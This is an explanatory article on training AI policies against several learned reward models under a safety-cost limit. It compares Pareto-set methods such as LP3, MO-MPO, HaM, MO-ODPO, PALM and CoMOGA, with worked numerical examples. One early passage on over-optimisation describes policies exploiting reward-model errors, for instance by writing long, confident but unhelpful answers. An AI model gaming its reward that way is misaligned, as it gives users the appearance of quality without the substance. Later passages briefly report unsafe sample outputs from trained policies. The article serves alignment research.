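# Multi-objective policy optimisation with safety constraints when learned reward models disagree

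## What it means for reward models to disagree under a safety limit

Multi-objective policy optimisation means training an AI system to score well on several measures at once. For chatbots and similar systems, these measures usually come from reward models, which are neural networks that learn from human or AI judgements to give higher scores to better behaviour. Developers often use several reward models because people want several things from the same system. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, name helpfulness, conciseness, factuality and harmlessness, and note that these can conflict. One reward model may rank an answer first while another ranks it near the bottom.

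Developers often treat safety as a limit, separate from reward. They use a cost model, a learned model that gives more harmful behaviour higher scores, and look for the best behaviour that keeps this cost under a threshold. When the reward models disagree, "best" has no single meaning, and the limit changes which compromises between them are available.

The policy being trained is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response.

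### From comparisons to scores

The raw material for a reward model is usually a pile of comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method of that name (RLHF for short), describes the standard way to turn such choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that makes the chance of preferring one item to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

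P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward model. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

To fit r, developers add a small output layer that produces a single number to a language model, then train the whole network to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces this penalty by pushing the two scores towards the order people chose.

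The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. In the usual version it maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and it is zero when they match. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would have an exact formula, which Li, Ju and Shroff give: multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A response that scores β points more than another thus becomes about 2.7 times likelier relative to it than it was before. Real networks only approximate this.

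The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a strong optimiser exploits its errors. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising a reward model's score after real quality has begun to fall. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at its training task, which is raising the reward model's score, but it may do so by learning, for instance, to write long and confident answers that help nobody. Lambert reproduces an experiment from 2022 in which Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy on only one of the two models. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. So two models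 of the same preferences can come to disagree simply because a policy has been trained to raise the score of one of them.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose one reward model gives two answers to a prompt the scores 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. The gap is 2 in both cases, so both models predict the same 88% probability that the first answer is preferred, and no number of comparisons between answers to that prompt could distinguish them. In general, adding a constant b(x) to all the scores for a prompt x doesn't change how well the model fits, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

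Within a single prompt this is harmless. The ranking of the responses stays the same, and so does the trained policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. It matters when someone compares scores from different models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study of combining several reward models, points out that the minimum or median of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant. With the scores above, the minimum is the first model's score, whatever the second model's ranking. The paper's remedy is a small extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Models that learn from ratings of single responses do not have this problem.

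Per-prompt constants also matter when comparing responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the top 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, which does not change the rankings within a prompt. Between 23% and 50% of the selected responses changed, and the average human rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairwise preferences, whose training objective does not determine the constant. The constant can still carry information about quality, so it is hard to know whether to remove it.

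The same freedom to shift scores affects safety limits. If developers fit a cost model to comparisons alone ("which of these two is more harmful?"), adding b(x) to its scores shifts the average cost of every policy by the same amount. The policies behave as before and keep their order from least to most harmful, but one that passed the limit may now fail it. A limit of 2 is therefore meaningful only after developers have fixed the zero point of the cost scale, for example by having people label single responses as harmful or harmless.

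### Four reasons why reward models disagree

Some disagreement between reward models comes only from differences in their zero points. The remaining disagreement has at least four sources, which call for different treatment.

Reward models may disagree because they measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and factuality. A fluent answer with an invented date can deserve a high score for helpfulness and a low one for factuality. Both scores are correct, so better data would not remove the disagreement, and someone has to decide how to trade one quality off against the other.

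Two reward models meant to measure the same quality can also differ because they learned from people who want different things. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods assume one underlying reward function and so treat disagreement among annotators as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) collects reasons to doubt that assumption: annotators may find a text ambiguous, interpret it differently or hold different values. It cites the PRISM study, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave preferences that varied with the person and the context.

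The Bradley-Terry model hides this kind of disagreement. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer, the formula assigns a score gap of about 0.4, whether every annotator leans slightly towards that answer or the annotators form two camps, each quite certain. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several reward functions instead, in proportions that match the annotators. In the 60% case, six functions out of ten would score the first answer higher and four the second. A split among the reward models would then reflect a split among the annotators, and averaging the models would hide it again.

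Reward models can disagree by chance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same short answer about who created Superman. Limited data and randomness in training are the likely causes. However, these were raw scores, so part of the spread may come from constants that can be added to a model's scores without changing how it ranks answers.

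Eisenstein and colleagues have cleaner evidence from three tasks, with 25 reward models at each of three sizes for each task, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and later fitting. On familiar data, models of the same size were almost equally accurate at each task, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks with pairwise data (summarisation and helpful dialogue). Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt would not change its choice, so such constants cannot explain the disagreement. Near-ties might explain some of it, because with 16 candidates a small change in the scores can change which response ranks first. But agreement on the ranking of responses also fell as a policy trained against one of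 the models, which near-ties alone do not obviously explain.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several wrong modelling assumptions that come with Bradley-Terry. The model does not allow ties in people's answers. It assumes preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. It also reduces every quality of a response to one score, so two developers whose data mix helpfulness and safety in different proportions will get different scores.

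The choice of starting network is a less obvious assumption. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the team found the same lean towards words about relationships for Gemma and words about individual achievement for Llama. They found it again when they trained their own models with identical data and settings. Averaging several models can reduce chance differences between them, but training five more Llama-based models and averaging them would not remove a lean that they all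 share.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. If that is right, some reward models disagree about preferences that the annotators never had.

A single disagreement can have several of these sources at once, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce chance errors, but averaging across two groups of people means deciding how much each group counts.

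### The problem stated exactly

Write Vᵢ(π) for the average score that policy π earns from reward model i, and cost(π) for its average cost. With m reward models and a safety threshold τ, the problem is:

maximise V₁(π), …, V_m(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ τ

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form but allows several costs, each with its own threshold. A policy counts as safe if its measured costs meet every threshold. It may still be harmful, since the cost model can be wrong.

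Policies scored on several objectives can't always be ranked from best to worst, because one policy may score higher on V₁ and another on V₂. Some policies can still be compared by dominance. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto set contains the policies that no other policy dominates, and their scores form the Pareto front. The safe Pareto set contains the safe policies that no other safe policy dominates.

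Developers can select a single policy from the set by choosing preference weights, which determine how much each objective counts. The simplest scalarisation, a formula that turns several scores into one, is the weighted sum w₁V₁ + … + w_mV_m, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For language models, Li, Ju and Shroff maximise this sum minus the β penalty for leaving the reference policy, while requiring certain rewards, such as one for harmlessness, to reach a minimum. A minimum on harmlessness is equivalent to a maximum on cost when cost is the negative of the harmlessness reward.

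### An example with four policies

Suppose a developer has four policies to choose from, two reward models and a cost limit of 2.

| Policy | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| B | 8 | 8 | 5 | no |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | yes |
| D | 2 | 9 | 1 | yes |

We first ignore the cost. B dominates C because B scores 8 on both models and C scores 5 on both. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto set, and most people would probably choose B.

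B is unsafe, however, so we have to apply the limit before comparing policies. The safe Pareto set is then A, C and D, because only B dominated C. Finding the Pareto set first and then deleting unsafe policies would leave only A, which reward model 2 scores at 2, and D, which reward model 1 scores at 2. That would remove C, the only safe compromise. Li, Shu and colleagues warn more generally that a policy can be Pareto optimal among safe policies even when an unsafe one dominates it.

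Training may still miss C after it is put back on the list. Suppose training maximises a weighted sum, with weight w on reward model 1 and 1 − w on reward model 2. A then scores 2 + 7w, D scores 9 − 7w, and C scores 5 whatever w is. C beats A only if w is below 3/7, and beats D only if w is above 4/7. No w meets both conditions, so a developer who tried every weighting would see only A and D.

Other formulas do select C. Tchebycheff scalarisation, for example, selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from the best safe score on each objective is smallest. The best safe score here is 9 on both objectives. With equal weights, C's largest shortfall is 4 points, while A's and D's are both 7, so this method selects C.

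Now suppose the developer tosses a coin before each conversation and runs A on heads and D on tails. The expected scores are (5.5, 5.5), and the cost is still 1. The coin toss dominates C, so C is no longer in the safe Pareto set. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. When policies must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, weighted sums can miss some Pareto optimal policies. When policies may act at random, positive weights reach all of them, because mixing fills in any dent in the front, including the one that contained C. But the weights don't always single out one policy. With equal weights, for example, A, D and every mixture of the two tie at 5.5, so the weights give no reason to prefer the even coin toss to either extreme.

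If the limit applies only to the average cost, a mixture can include a policy that exceeds it. For example, a mixture that runs B a quarter of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and D has an average cost of exactly 2, which is within the limit. Its expected scores are (6.125, 6.125), which beat the coin toss. This mixture counts as safe, but in a quarter of conversations people get a policy whose cost is two and a half times the limit. If the limit instead applies to every policy that a draw might select, B is excluded and the coin toss remains the choice.

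So whether C belongs in the set depends on whether random mixing is allowed, and mixing is not always a fair substitute for a compromise. Each conversation with the coin-toss system scores either (9, 2) or (2, 9), and 5.5 is only the average. If the reward models represent two qualities, the scores may even out for a person who comes back often. If they represent two groups of people, each person gets the policy made for the other group half the time. A developer could reasonably prefer C, even though its average is half a point lower on each score.

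### Three ways to proceed

One approach computes the safe Pareto set and lets a person choose from it, here among A, C and D (or the mixtures, where mixing is allowed). The second merges the reward models into one cautious estimate before training. If that estimate is the lower of the two scores, A and D score 2 and C scores 5, so C is chosen, whereas a plain average would have rejected it. The third fixes the requirements in advance and trains one policy to meet them, usually with penalties that adjust automatically during training. Maximising reward model 1 while requiring at least 4 from reward model 2 and a cost of at most 2 also gives C, but if the developer leaves out the requirement on reward model 2, the result is A.

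The best choice among these approaches depends largely on facts about the reward models that can't be determined from their scores. Taking the lower score is a sensible precaution if both models estimate the same human preference and either might be wrong, but it is harder to justify if they measure different things. It also doesn't protect against mistakes that both models share. All three approaches treat the cost column as correct, so any errors in the cost model affect their results. When several policies meet the safety limit, someone still has to choose among them, or has already done so by setting the weights and the requirements.

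## The case for returning a set of safe policies

A developer who fixes the preference weights before training settles the conflict between reward models without seeing the alternatives, and users see only the resulting policy. If the models conflict because people want different things, more data won't show which side to favour. Advocates of returning a set therefore argue that training should rule out only unsafe and dominated policies, and that people should choose among the rest after comparing them.

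### Trade-offs that people cannot state in advance

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, put the argument in terms of a utility function, a scalarisation that reflects what people want. If developers know this function and expect it to stay the same, they can train one policy for it. If the function is unknown, likely to change or hard to write down, they can learn a set of policies, each best under a different version of it, and choose between them when the system is in use. If the people affected compare the policies directly, nobody has to write the function down.

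A set also lets users whose priorities change switch to a different policy without a new training run. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent, built by Harland and colleagues in 2023, that learns a Pareto set and observes how a person reacts to each action. When the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what they want and switches to a policy that fits. By contrast, a formula fixed in advance for a whole population may represent only the average preference and neglect minorities.

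It is hard for people to choose a policy by setting weights, because they can't easily predict how the weights will affect it. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. A policy trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may still not behave as the user wanted. In the earlier example with four policies, a weighted sum picks A from the three safe ones whenever reward model 1 has a weight above 0.5, and D whenever the weight is below 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.51 to 0.99 changes nothing, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the scores from (9, 2) to (2, 9). People who are given A, C and D can compare them directly instead of guessing which weights will produce the policy they want.

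The argument is weaker when reward models disagree by chance. Two noisy estimates of the same preference also produce a Pareto front, but the policies along it may differ mainly in which model's errors they exploit. A choice between those policies does not reflect any difference in what people want.

### Safety limits that developers know only roughly

A safety threshold can be as hard to specify as a weight. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, a study of robot control, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out that it is difficult to know beforehand how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. Setting a threshold is harder with a learned cost model, because a cost of 2 means little until someone has read the responses of a policy that scores 2.

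A developer can postpone choosing a cost limit by treating cost as another objective to minimise. If the four policies are compared on cost as well as both reward models, B no longer dominates C, because B costs 5 and C costs 1, so all four belong to the Pareto set. After choosing a limit, the developer discards the policies that exceed it, then any that another remaining policy dominates on the reward models alone. A limit of 2 leaves A, C and D, and a limit of 5 leaves A, B and D. The developer also learns that raising the limit from 2 to 5 would allow a compromise that scores 3 points more on each reward model, which they would not have learned by training one policy at a limit of 2.

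The same procedure works for any limit because, apart from ties in reward, the larger set contains the safe Pareto set for every possible limit. Let π be a safe policy that no other safe policy dominates on the reward models. Any policy that dominates π when cost is also counted has a cost no higher than π's, so it is also safe. It cannot score higher than π on any reward model, because it would then dominate π on the reward models alone. It can therefore only match π's rewards at a lower cost, in which case it can replace π.

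The larger set also contains policies whose cost far exceeds any limit the developer would accept, and training them wastes effort. A developer who knows roughly where the limit lies can limit the search to the acceptable range.

### How LP3 searches within a limit

*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) presents Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), a method that can return a set of safe policies. Its companion page, *Set of Policies*, explains that practitioners often have no exact threshold in mind and want all the good policies whose costs fall within a certain range.

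LP3 starts from a constrained multi-objective Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations and actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, a separate reward for each objective, and thresholds for some objectives. Costs are treated as negative rewards, so a threshold is a minimum. For each objective, a network learns a value estimate Q, which predicts the total future reward if the agent takes a given action and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less.

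Two modules then learn at the same time. The policy module takes a preference setting, which says how much each objective counts, and trains a policy for it. The preference module looks for settings whose policies meet the thresholds, and rates each one by a fitness function:

min(0, Q − β)

Here β is the threshold, not the weight on the KL penalty. If the threshold is −3, a setting whose policy has an estimated value of −5 gets a fitness of −2. Settings with estimated values of −3, −2 and −1 all get 0.

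Fitness stops rising at zero, so the search does not favour one acceptable setting over another. Without that cap, the search would keep moving towards lower cost. For a robot with a cost on movement, it could end with a policy that hardly moves.

The version of LP3 that returns a set of policies learns a distribution over preference settings. Its policy network takes a setting as an extra input, so one network represents many policies, and a person can switch between them by changing that input.

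Huang and colleagues obtain older methods as special cases of the same framework. Lagrangian relaxation, for example, maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into a weighted sum of reward and negative cost, with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), so a λ of 3 gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Adjusting λ until the policy meets the cost limit is therefore a way of adjusting a preference weight, and it usually produces one policy at one weighting.

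### Limits on influence in place of weights

In a weighted sum, an objective's influence depends on both its weight and the size of its rewards. To avoid the dependence on reward size, the set-producing version of LP3 uses Abdolmaleki and colleagues' multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MO-MPO). MO-MPO expresses preferences as limits on how far each objective may move the policy in one update.

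Each update begins by working out, for every objective k separately, how that objective alone would change the policy:

q_k(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(Q_k(s, a) / η_k)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", s is the situation, a is an action, and π_old is the current policy. The new probabilities q_k favour actions with high values, and more strongly when η_k is small. The algorithm chooses η_k so that the average KL divergence between q_k and the current policy stays within a limit ε_k. A larger ε_k gives objective k more influence, and an ε_k of 0 gives it none. The algorithm then fits one policy to all the q_k, while also limiting how much the policy may change overall.

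Multiplying all of an objective's rewards by 20 also makes η_k 20 times larger, so the update stays the same. Adding a constant to all of an objective's values in a given state doesn't change the update either, which would be useful with reward models fitted to comparisons. Both changes can affect LP3's fitness function, because it compares Q with a fixed threshold.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on a toy problem with three actions and two objectives. At first, MO-MPO and a version that used weighted sums learned similar policies. They then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The weighted version chose the best action for the first objective even with a weight of 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second, while MO-MPO's choices did not change.

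They also measured how well each method covers the Pareto front. In Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game with a trade-off between treasure and time, the front has ten points. Weighted sums found eight of them across 101 weightings, and MO-MPO found all ten across 303 settings. This is weak evidence against weighted sums, since MO-MPO had three times as many runs and they expected better-chosen weights to find all ten.

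The robotics results are more informative. The team compared fronts by hypervolume, the volume of score combinations, measured from a fixed poor result, that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. For a simulated humanoid that had to run fast with little effort, MO-MPO's hypervolume was 7.1 million and the weighted version's was 6.4 million. With an effort penalty ten times larger, the figures were 69 million and 26 million. However, the weighted version had the larger hypervolume when the task was to imitate recorded human movement. The team argued that some of the weighted version's policies for this task put far too much or too little emphasis on one objective.

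MO-MPO on its own needs a separate training run for every policy in the set, which, according to the MO-MPO paper, takes a lot of computation. LP3 avoids most of that computation by training a single network that takes the preference as an input.

### What LP3 achieved on robots

Huang and colleagues report that their framework yields new algorithms that outperform existing approaches. They say these include the version that returns a set of policies, which they consider useful when the exact constraint is not known beforehand.

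*Set of Policies* gives an example in which a humanoid learns to run with a limit of −3 per time step on the cost of motor effort. With a setting from the 5% point of the learned distribution, the humanoid ran fast and flailed its arms. With a setting from the 75% point, the same network produced the same running style, but slower and more controlled. A person could choose between the two by watching the videos, without knowing what the settings meant.

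Other LP3 experiments used three and four objectives. One humanoid walking task had four, two of which had thresholds. Effort could not exceed 1.5 per time step, and a reward for moving left had to exceed 400 per episode. The other two objectives were rewards for walking in any direction and for moving forward. As the preference for moving left increased, the humanoid went from walking forward to walking diagonally and then sideways.

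The walking results looked similar across training runs with different random starting points, but the running results varied. For running, a single training run therefore returns only some of the good policies within the limit, and a person choosing from its set would miss the styles that other runs found.

The LP3 paper acknowledges that the method also relies on accurate value estimates. The preference module judges settings by Q, a predicted value. If Q is too high by 1 and the threshold is −3, the module will accept policies whose true value is −4. Since one network predicts values for every preference setting, it may be accurate for some policies in the set and wrong for others.

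The rewards in these experiments were also written by hand. Researchers can compute speed, direction and motor effort exactly in a simulator, so LP3 only had to estimate how much of each a policy would collect. With learned reward and cost models, the scores themselves can be wrong too. The experiments show that LP3 can find a set of policies within a limit when the objectives are correct, but they don't test what happens when learned models disagree.

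### Sets of language models from learned rewards

Work on language models does use learned reward models. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train several policies together and leave the choice until afterwards. Their method, HaM, maximises the hypervolume of the whole group. For two policies with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) on two objectives, this is

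a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) · min(b₁, b₂)

Each of a policy's scores measures how probable the policy makes the responses that a reward model rates highly. Two identical policies that both score (0.6, 0.6) have a hypervolume of 0.36, while two that score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) have a hypervolume of 0.45, so training rewards a group for being varied as well as good. To save memory, the policies share one network and differ only in their final layer.

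With five policies, Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with two other methods on several pairs of objectives, using three training set-ups for each pair. For harmlessness and humour, HaM's front dominated both of the other methods' fronts in all three set-ups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both in one set-up, only one in another, and neither in the third.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train one steerable policy instead. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats a short cycle:

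1. Draw random weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and write them in front of the prompt.
2. Have the policy produce two responses.
3. Score both with each reward model, which sees the prompt without the weights, and combine the scores using those weights.
4. Train the policy to make the response with the higher total more likely relative to the other.

After training, a user changes the policy's behaviour by changing the weights in the prompt. Across 11 weightings from one extreme to the other, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated that of every method it was compared with except one, which blends separately trained specialist policies. That method reached the highest score on each single reward but offered worse compromises. When training on helpfulness and harmlessness sampled mostly extreme weights, the MO-ODPO policy could be helpful or harmless but could not balance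 the two.

More recent work supports the idea of one steerable policy. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that a single model steered through its prompt reached a Pareto front comparable to that of models trained separately for each weighting. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, because a weighted sum can leave several policies tied or jump between extremes. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, the paper proves that each set of positive weights leads to exactly one combination of scores, and that this combination changes gradually with the weights as long as none comes too close to zero. Its experiments used benchmark control tasks and no language models.

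A set that people are to inspect also has to be small. Kim and colleagues build one from the observation that a policy trained for one weighting is nearly the best for similar weightings. Their algorithm, PALM, lays a grid over the possible weights, trains a new policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then removes policies that the others make unnecessary. For d reward models, the finished set has at most

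d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d − 1)

policies, where smaller values of μ and α demand a closer match to the best policy for each weighting. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the bound is about 1,100 policies for two reward models and more than 900,000 for three. These are worst cases, and in experiments PALM trained far fewer policies than its grid contained. Still, the growth is a problem for a view that wants every value represented. Vamplew and colleagues note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of objectives, with most work considering two to four, while one well-known theory of human values lists ten.

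### Whether the language-model sets are safe

None of these language-model methods returns a set in which every policy must meet a fixed safety threshold. HaM, MO-ODPO and PALM treat harmlessness as one more objective to trade off against the others. So does *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), which uses the term "safety alignment" for a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

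Covering every trade-off can require including unsafe policies. PALM guarantees a nearly optimal policy for every weighting, including those that give harmlessness zero weight. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a policy that is nearly optimal under such a weighting can be unsafe. HaM's sample responses also show a set containing an unsafe policy. When asked about drugs for suicide, one policy listed some and another declined to help.

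Developers could measure the cost of each policy in a finished set and discard any that exceed the limit. Kim and colleagues recommend small sets partly because they make this inspection practical. However, the remaining policies may not include a good compromise. In the four-policy example, deleting B from the Pareto set left only the extremes, A and D.

For a steerable policy, developers could instead restrict the weights that users may choose, but this doesn't limit harm. Gupta and colleagues gave several systems weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and asked them how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, but another system with the same weights suggested writing a fake résumé. They acknowledge that weights can guide outcomes but cannot guarantee them.

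Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) come closer to a threshold in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. Their method, MOPO, draws on LP3's line of work and maximises one preference while keeping the others above minimum levels, which they call "tunable safety thresholds". To allow for estimation error, MOPO applies each minimum to a deliberately low estimate of the policy's performance. But they say that the right minimums are unknown in practice, so MOPO regularly resets each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy wins 60% of comparisons on harmlessness, the next minimum is 54%. If the policy then falls to that level, the following minimum is about 49%. Resetting the minimums this way can stop sudden drops, but it does not enforce a lasting limit. In a test with three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness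 and 0.17 on harmlessness, while a rival method without such minimums scored 0.18 and 0.20.

Li, Ju and Shroff's method keeps its thresholds fixed and works with learned reward models, but it trains one policy for one choice of weights. A developer could repeat it with many different weights to get a set of policies all trained to meet the same thresholds, but each policy would need a full training run.

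*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by applying a cost limit while the model generates its response. It fits only one number, the penalty on cost, using a small set of examples. A developer who knows the limit only as a range should therefore be able to try several thresholds with little computation and compare the results. But the method uses a single reward model, so someone has to settle any conflict between rewards before using it.

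## How the safe set is computed, and with what guarantees

Training changes a policy's parameters, the numbers in its network, in many small steps. Each objective has a gradient, a list of how fast its score would rise as each parameter increased. A step along one objective's gradient raises that objective fastest, but it may lower another objective or push the cost over its limit. Methods for computing a safe set handle such steps differently. They also differ in what their designers can prove about how close the returned policies come to the safe Pareto front, and about whether those policies, or the ones tried along the way, break a limit.

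### Gradients that point in opposing directions

The inner product of a step and an objective's gradient is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a small step, it is roughly the change in the objective's score, so a negative value means the step harms that objective. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) counts two objectives as conflicting if the inner product of their gradients is negative. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to the step itself, and counts a conflict only if the step lowers some objective.

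Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of rewards 1 and 2 are (3, 4) and (−1, 0). Their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 4 × 0 = −3, so the gradients conflict. A developer who weights the rewards equally would step along the average gradient, (1, 2), which is about (0.045, 0.089) when shortened to a length of 0.1. This step raises reward 1 by 0.49 and lowers reward 2 by 0.045. But the step (−0.045, 0.089), which has the same length, raises reward 1 by 0.22 and reward 2 by 0.045. In general, some small step improves both rewards unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

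The averaged step is not obviously a mistake, since trade-offs involve losses and the weighted sum did go up. With finitely many situations and actions, following a weighted sum leads to a Pareto optimal policy. With neural networks, however, training can get stuck at a poor policy that no small step improves. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable problem that has two objectives and one constraint. Their method reached the best safe trade-offs from all four starting points. From one of these points, where the first objective's gradient was much larger than the second's, the weighted sum ended up at a local optimum for the first objective alone. Gu and colleagues acknowledge evidence that plain weighted sums are often competitive, but suspect that these sums do worse once there are safety limits.

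### CoMOGA: objectives as extra constraints

The method that Kim and colleagues propose, CoMOGA, rewrites every objective as a constraint. Ordinary training looks for the largest gain from a step of limited size. CoMOGA looks for the smallest step that gives every objective a required gain:

gᵢ · Δ ≥ wᵢ · ε · ‖gᵢ‖ for every objective i

Here Δ is the step, gᵢ is the objective's gradient, ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length, wᵢ is the preference weight and ε is the maximum length of a step. The most that objective i could gain from a step of length ε is ε‖gᵢ‖, so the weight sets what share of that maximum the step has to deliver. The safety limit joins the same list of conditions:

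b · Δ + cost(π) ≤ τ

where b is the gradient of the cost. If the smallest step that meets all the conditions is longer than ε, CoMOGA shortens it.

In the two-parameter example, the gradients have lengths 5 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and equal weights, the required gains are 0.25 and 0.05. The smallest step that achieves both gains is (−0.05, 0.1). This is slightly too long, so it is scaled down to (−0.045, 0.089), the step that improved both rewards earlier.

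If all of reward 1's scores are multiplied by 20, its gradient becomes (60, 80) and the required gain becomes 5. This multiplies both sides of the condition on the step by 20, so CoMOGA takes the same step as before. The plain average of the gradients, however, becomes (29.5, 40), which is almost entirely determined by reward 1. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores for a prompt also leaves CoMOGA's step unchanged, as with MO-MPO. The cost model still needs a fixed zero point because the safety condition contains the cost itself.

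Sometimes no step satisfies both the conditions on the rewards and the cost limits. Suppose the cost is 1.5, the limit is 2 and the cost gradient is (0, 10). The second parameter can then rise by at most 0.05, but meeting the conditions on both rewards requires a rise of at least 0.1. In that case CoMOGA makes no update. If the policy already breaks a limit, CoMOGA drops the conditions on the rewards and takes the smallest step that would restore the limits.

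CoMOGA produces a set of policies by computing such steps for many sampled preferences. It then trains one network, which takes the preference as an extra input, to imitate all the resulting policies.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on six simulated robot tasks with safety limits. In two of them, a two-legged or four-legged robot had to match a commanded velocity and save energy, within limits on balance, body height and the timing of its footsteps. In the other four, wheeled or sliding robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. CoMOGA met every limit and had the largest hypervolume on all six tasks. LP3 did about as well on the four-legged robot but worse on the two-legged one, and it broke a limit in at least one of the hazard tasks. On six standard tasks without safety limits, CoMOGA had the largest hypervolume on only three.

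Kim and colleagues also replaced one part of CoMOGA at a time on the walking tasks. Replacing the conditions on the rewards with a weighted sum kept the robots within the limits but lowered the hypervolume. Replacing the direct safety condition with Lagrange multipliers made training unstable. They attribute this to updating the multiplier and the policy together, so that an error in either leads to errors in the other. These tests are better evidence than the comparison with rival methods because each changes only one thing.

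CoMOGA's main weakness is that it rejects any step that lowers an objective, so Kim and colleagues warn that its policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. In the four-policy example, a policy that has reached C's scores of (5, 5) could not move on to A's (9, 2), because reward 2 would have to fall. The set then fails to serve people who want the extreme policies.

The convergence proof has a similar gap. Kim and colleagues prove that, with finitely many situations and actions, a slightly modified CoMOGA converges to a policy that no other safe policy dominates. But they show that this policy is best for the weights the training settles on, which may not be the weights the user asked for. The theorem therefore guarantees a point on the safe front for each preference, but not that different preferences lead to different points.

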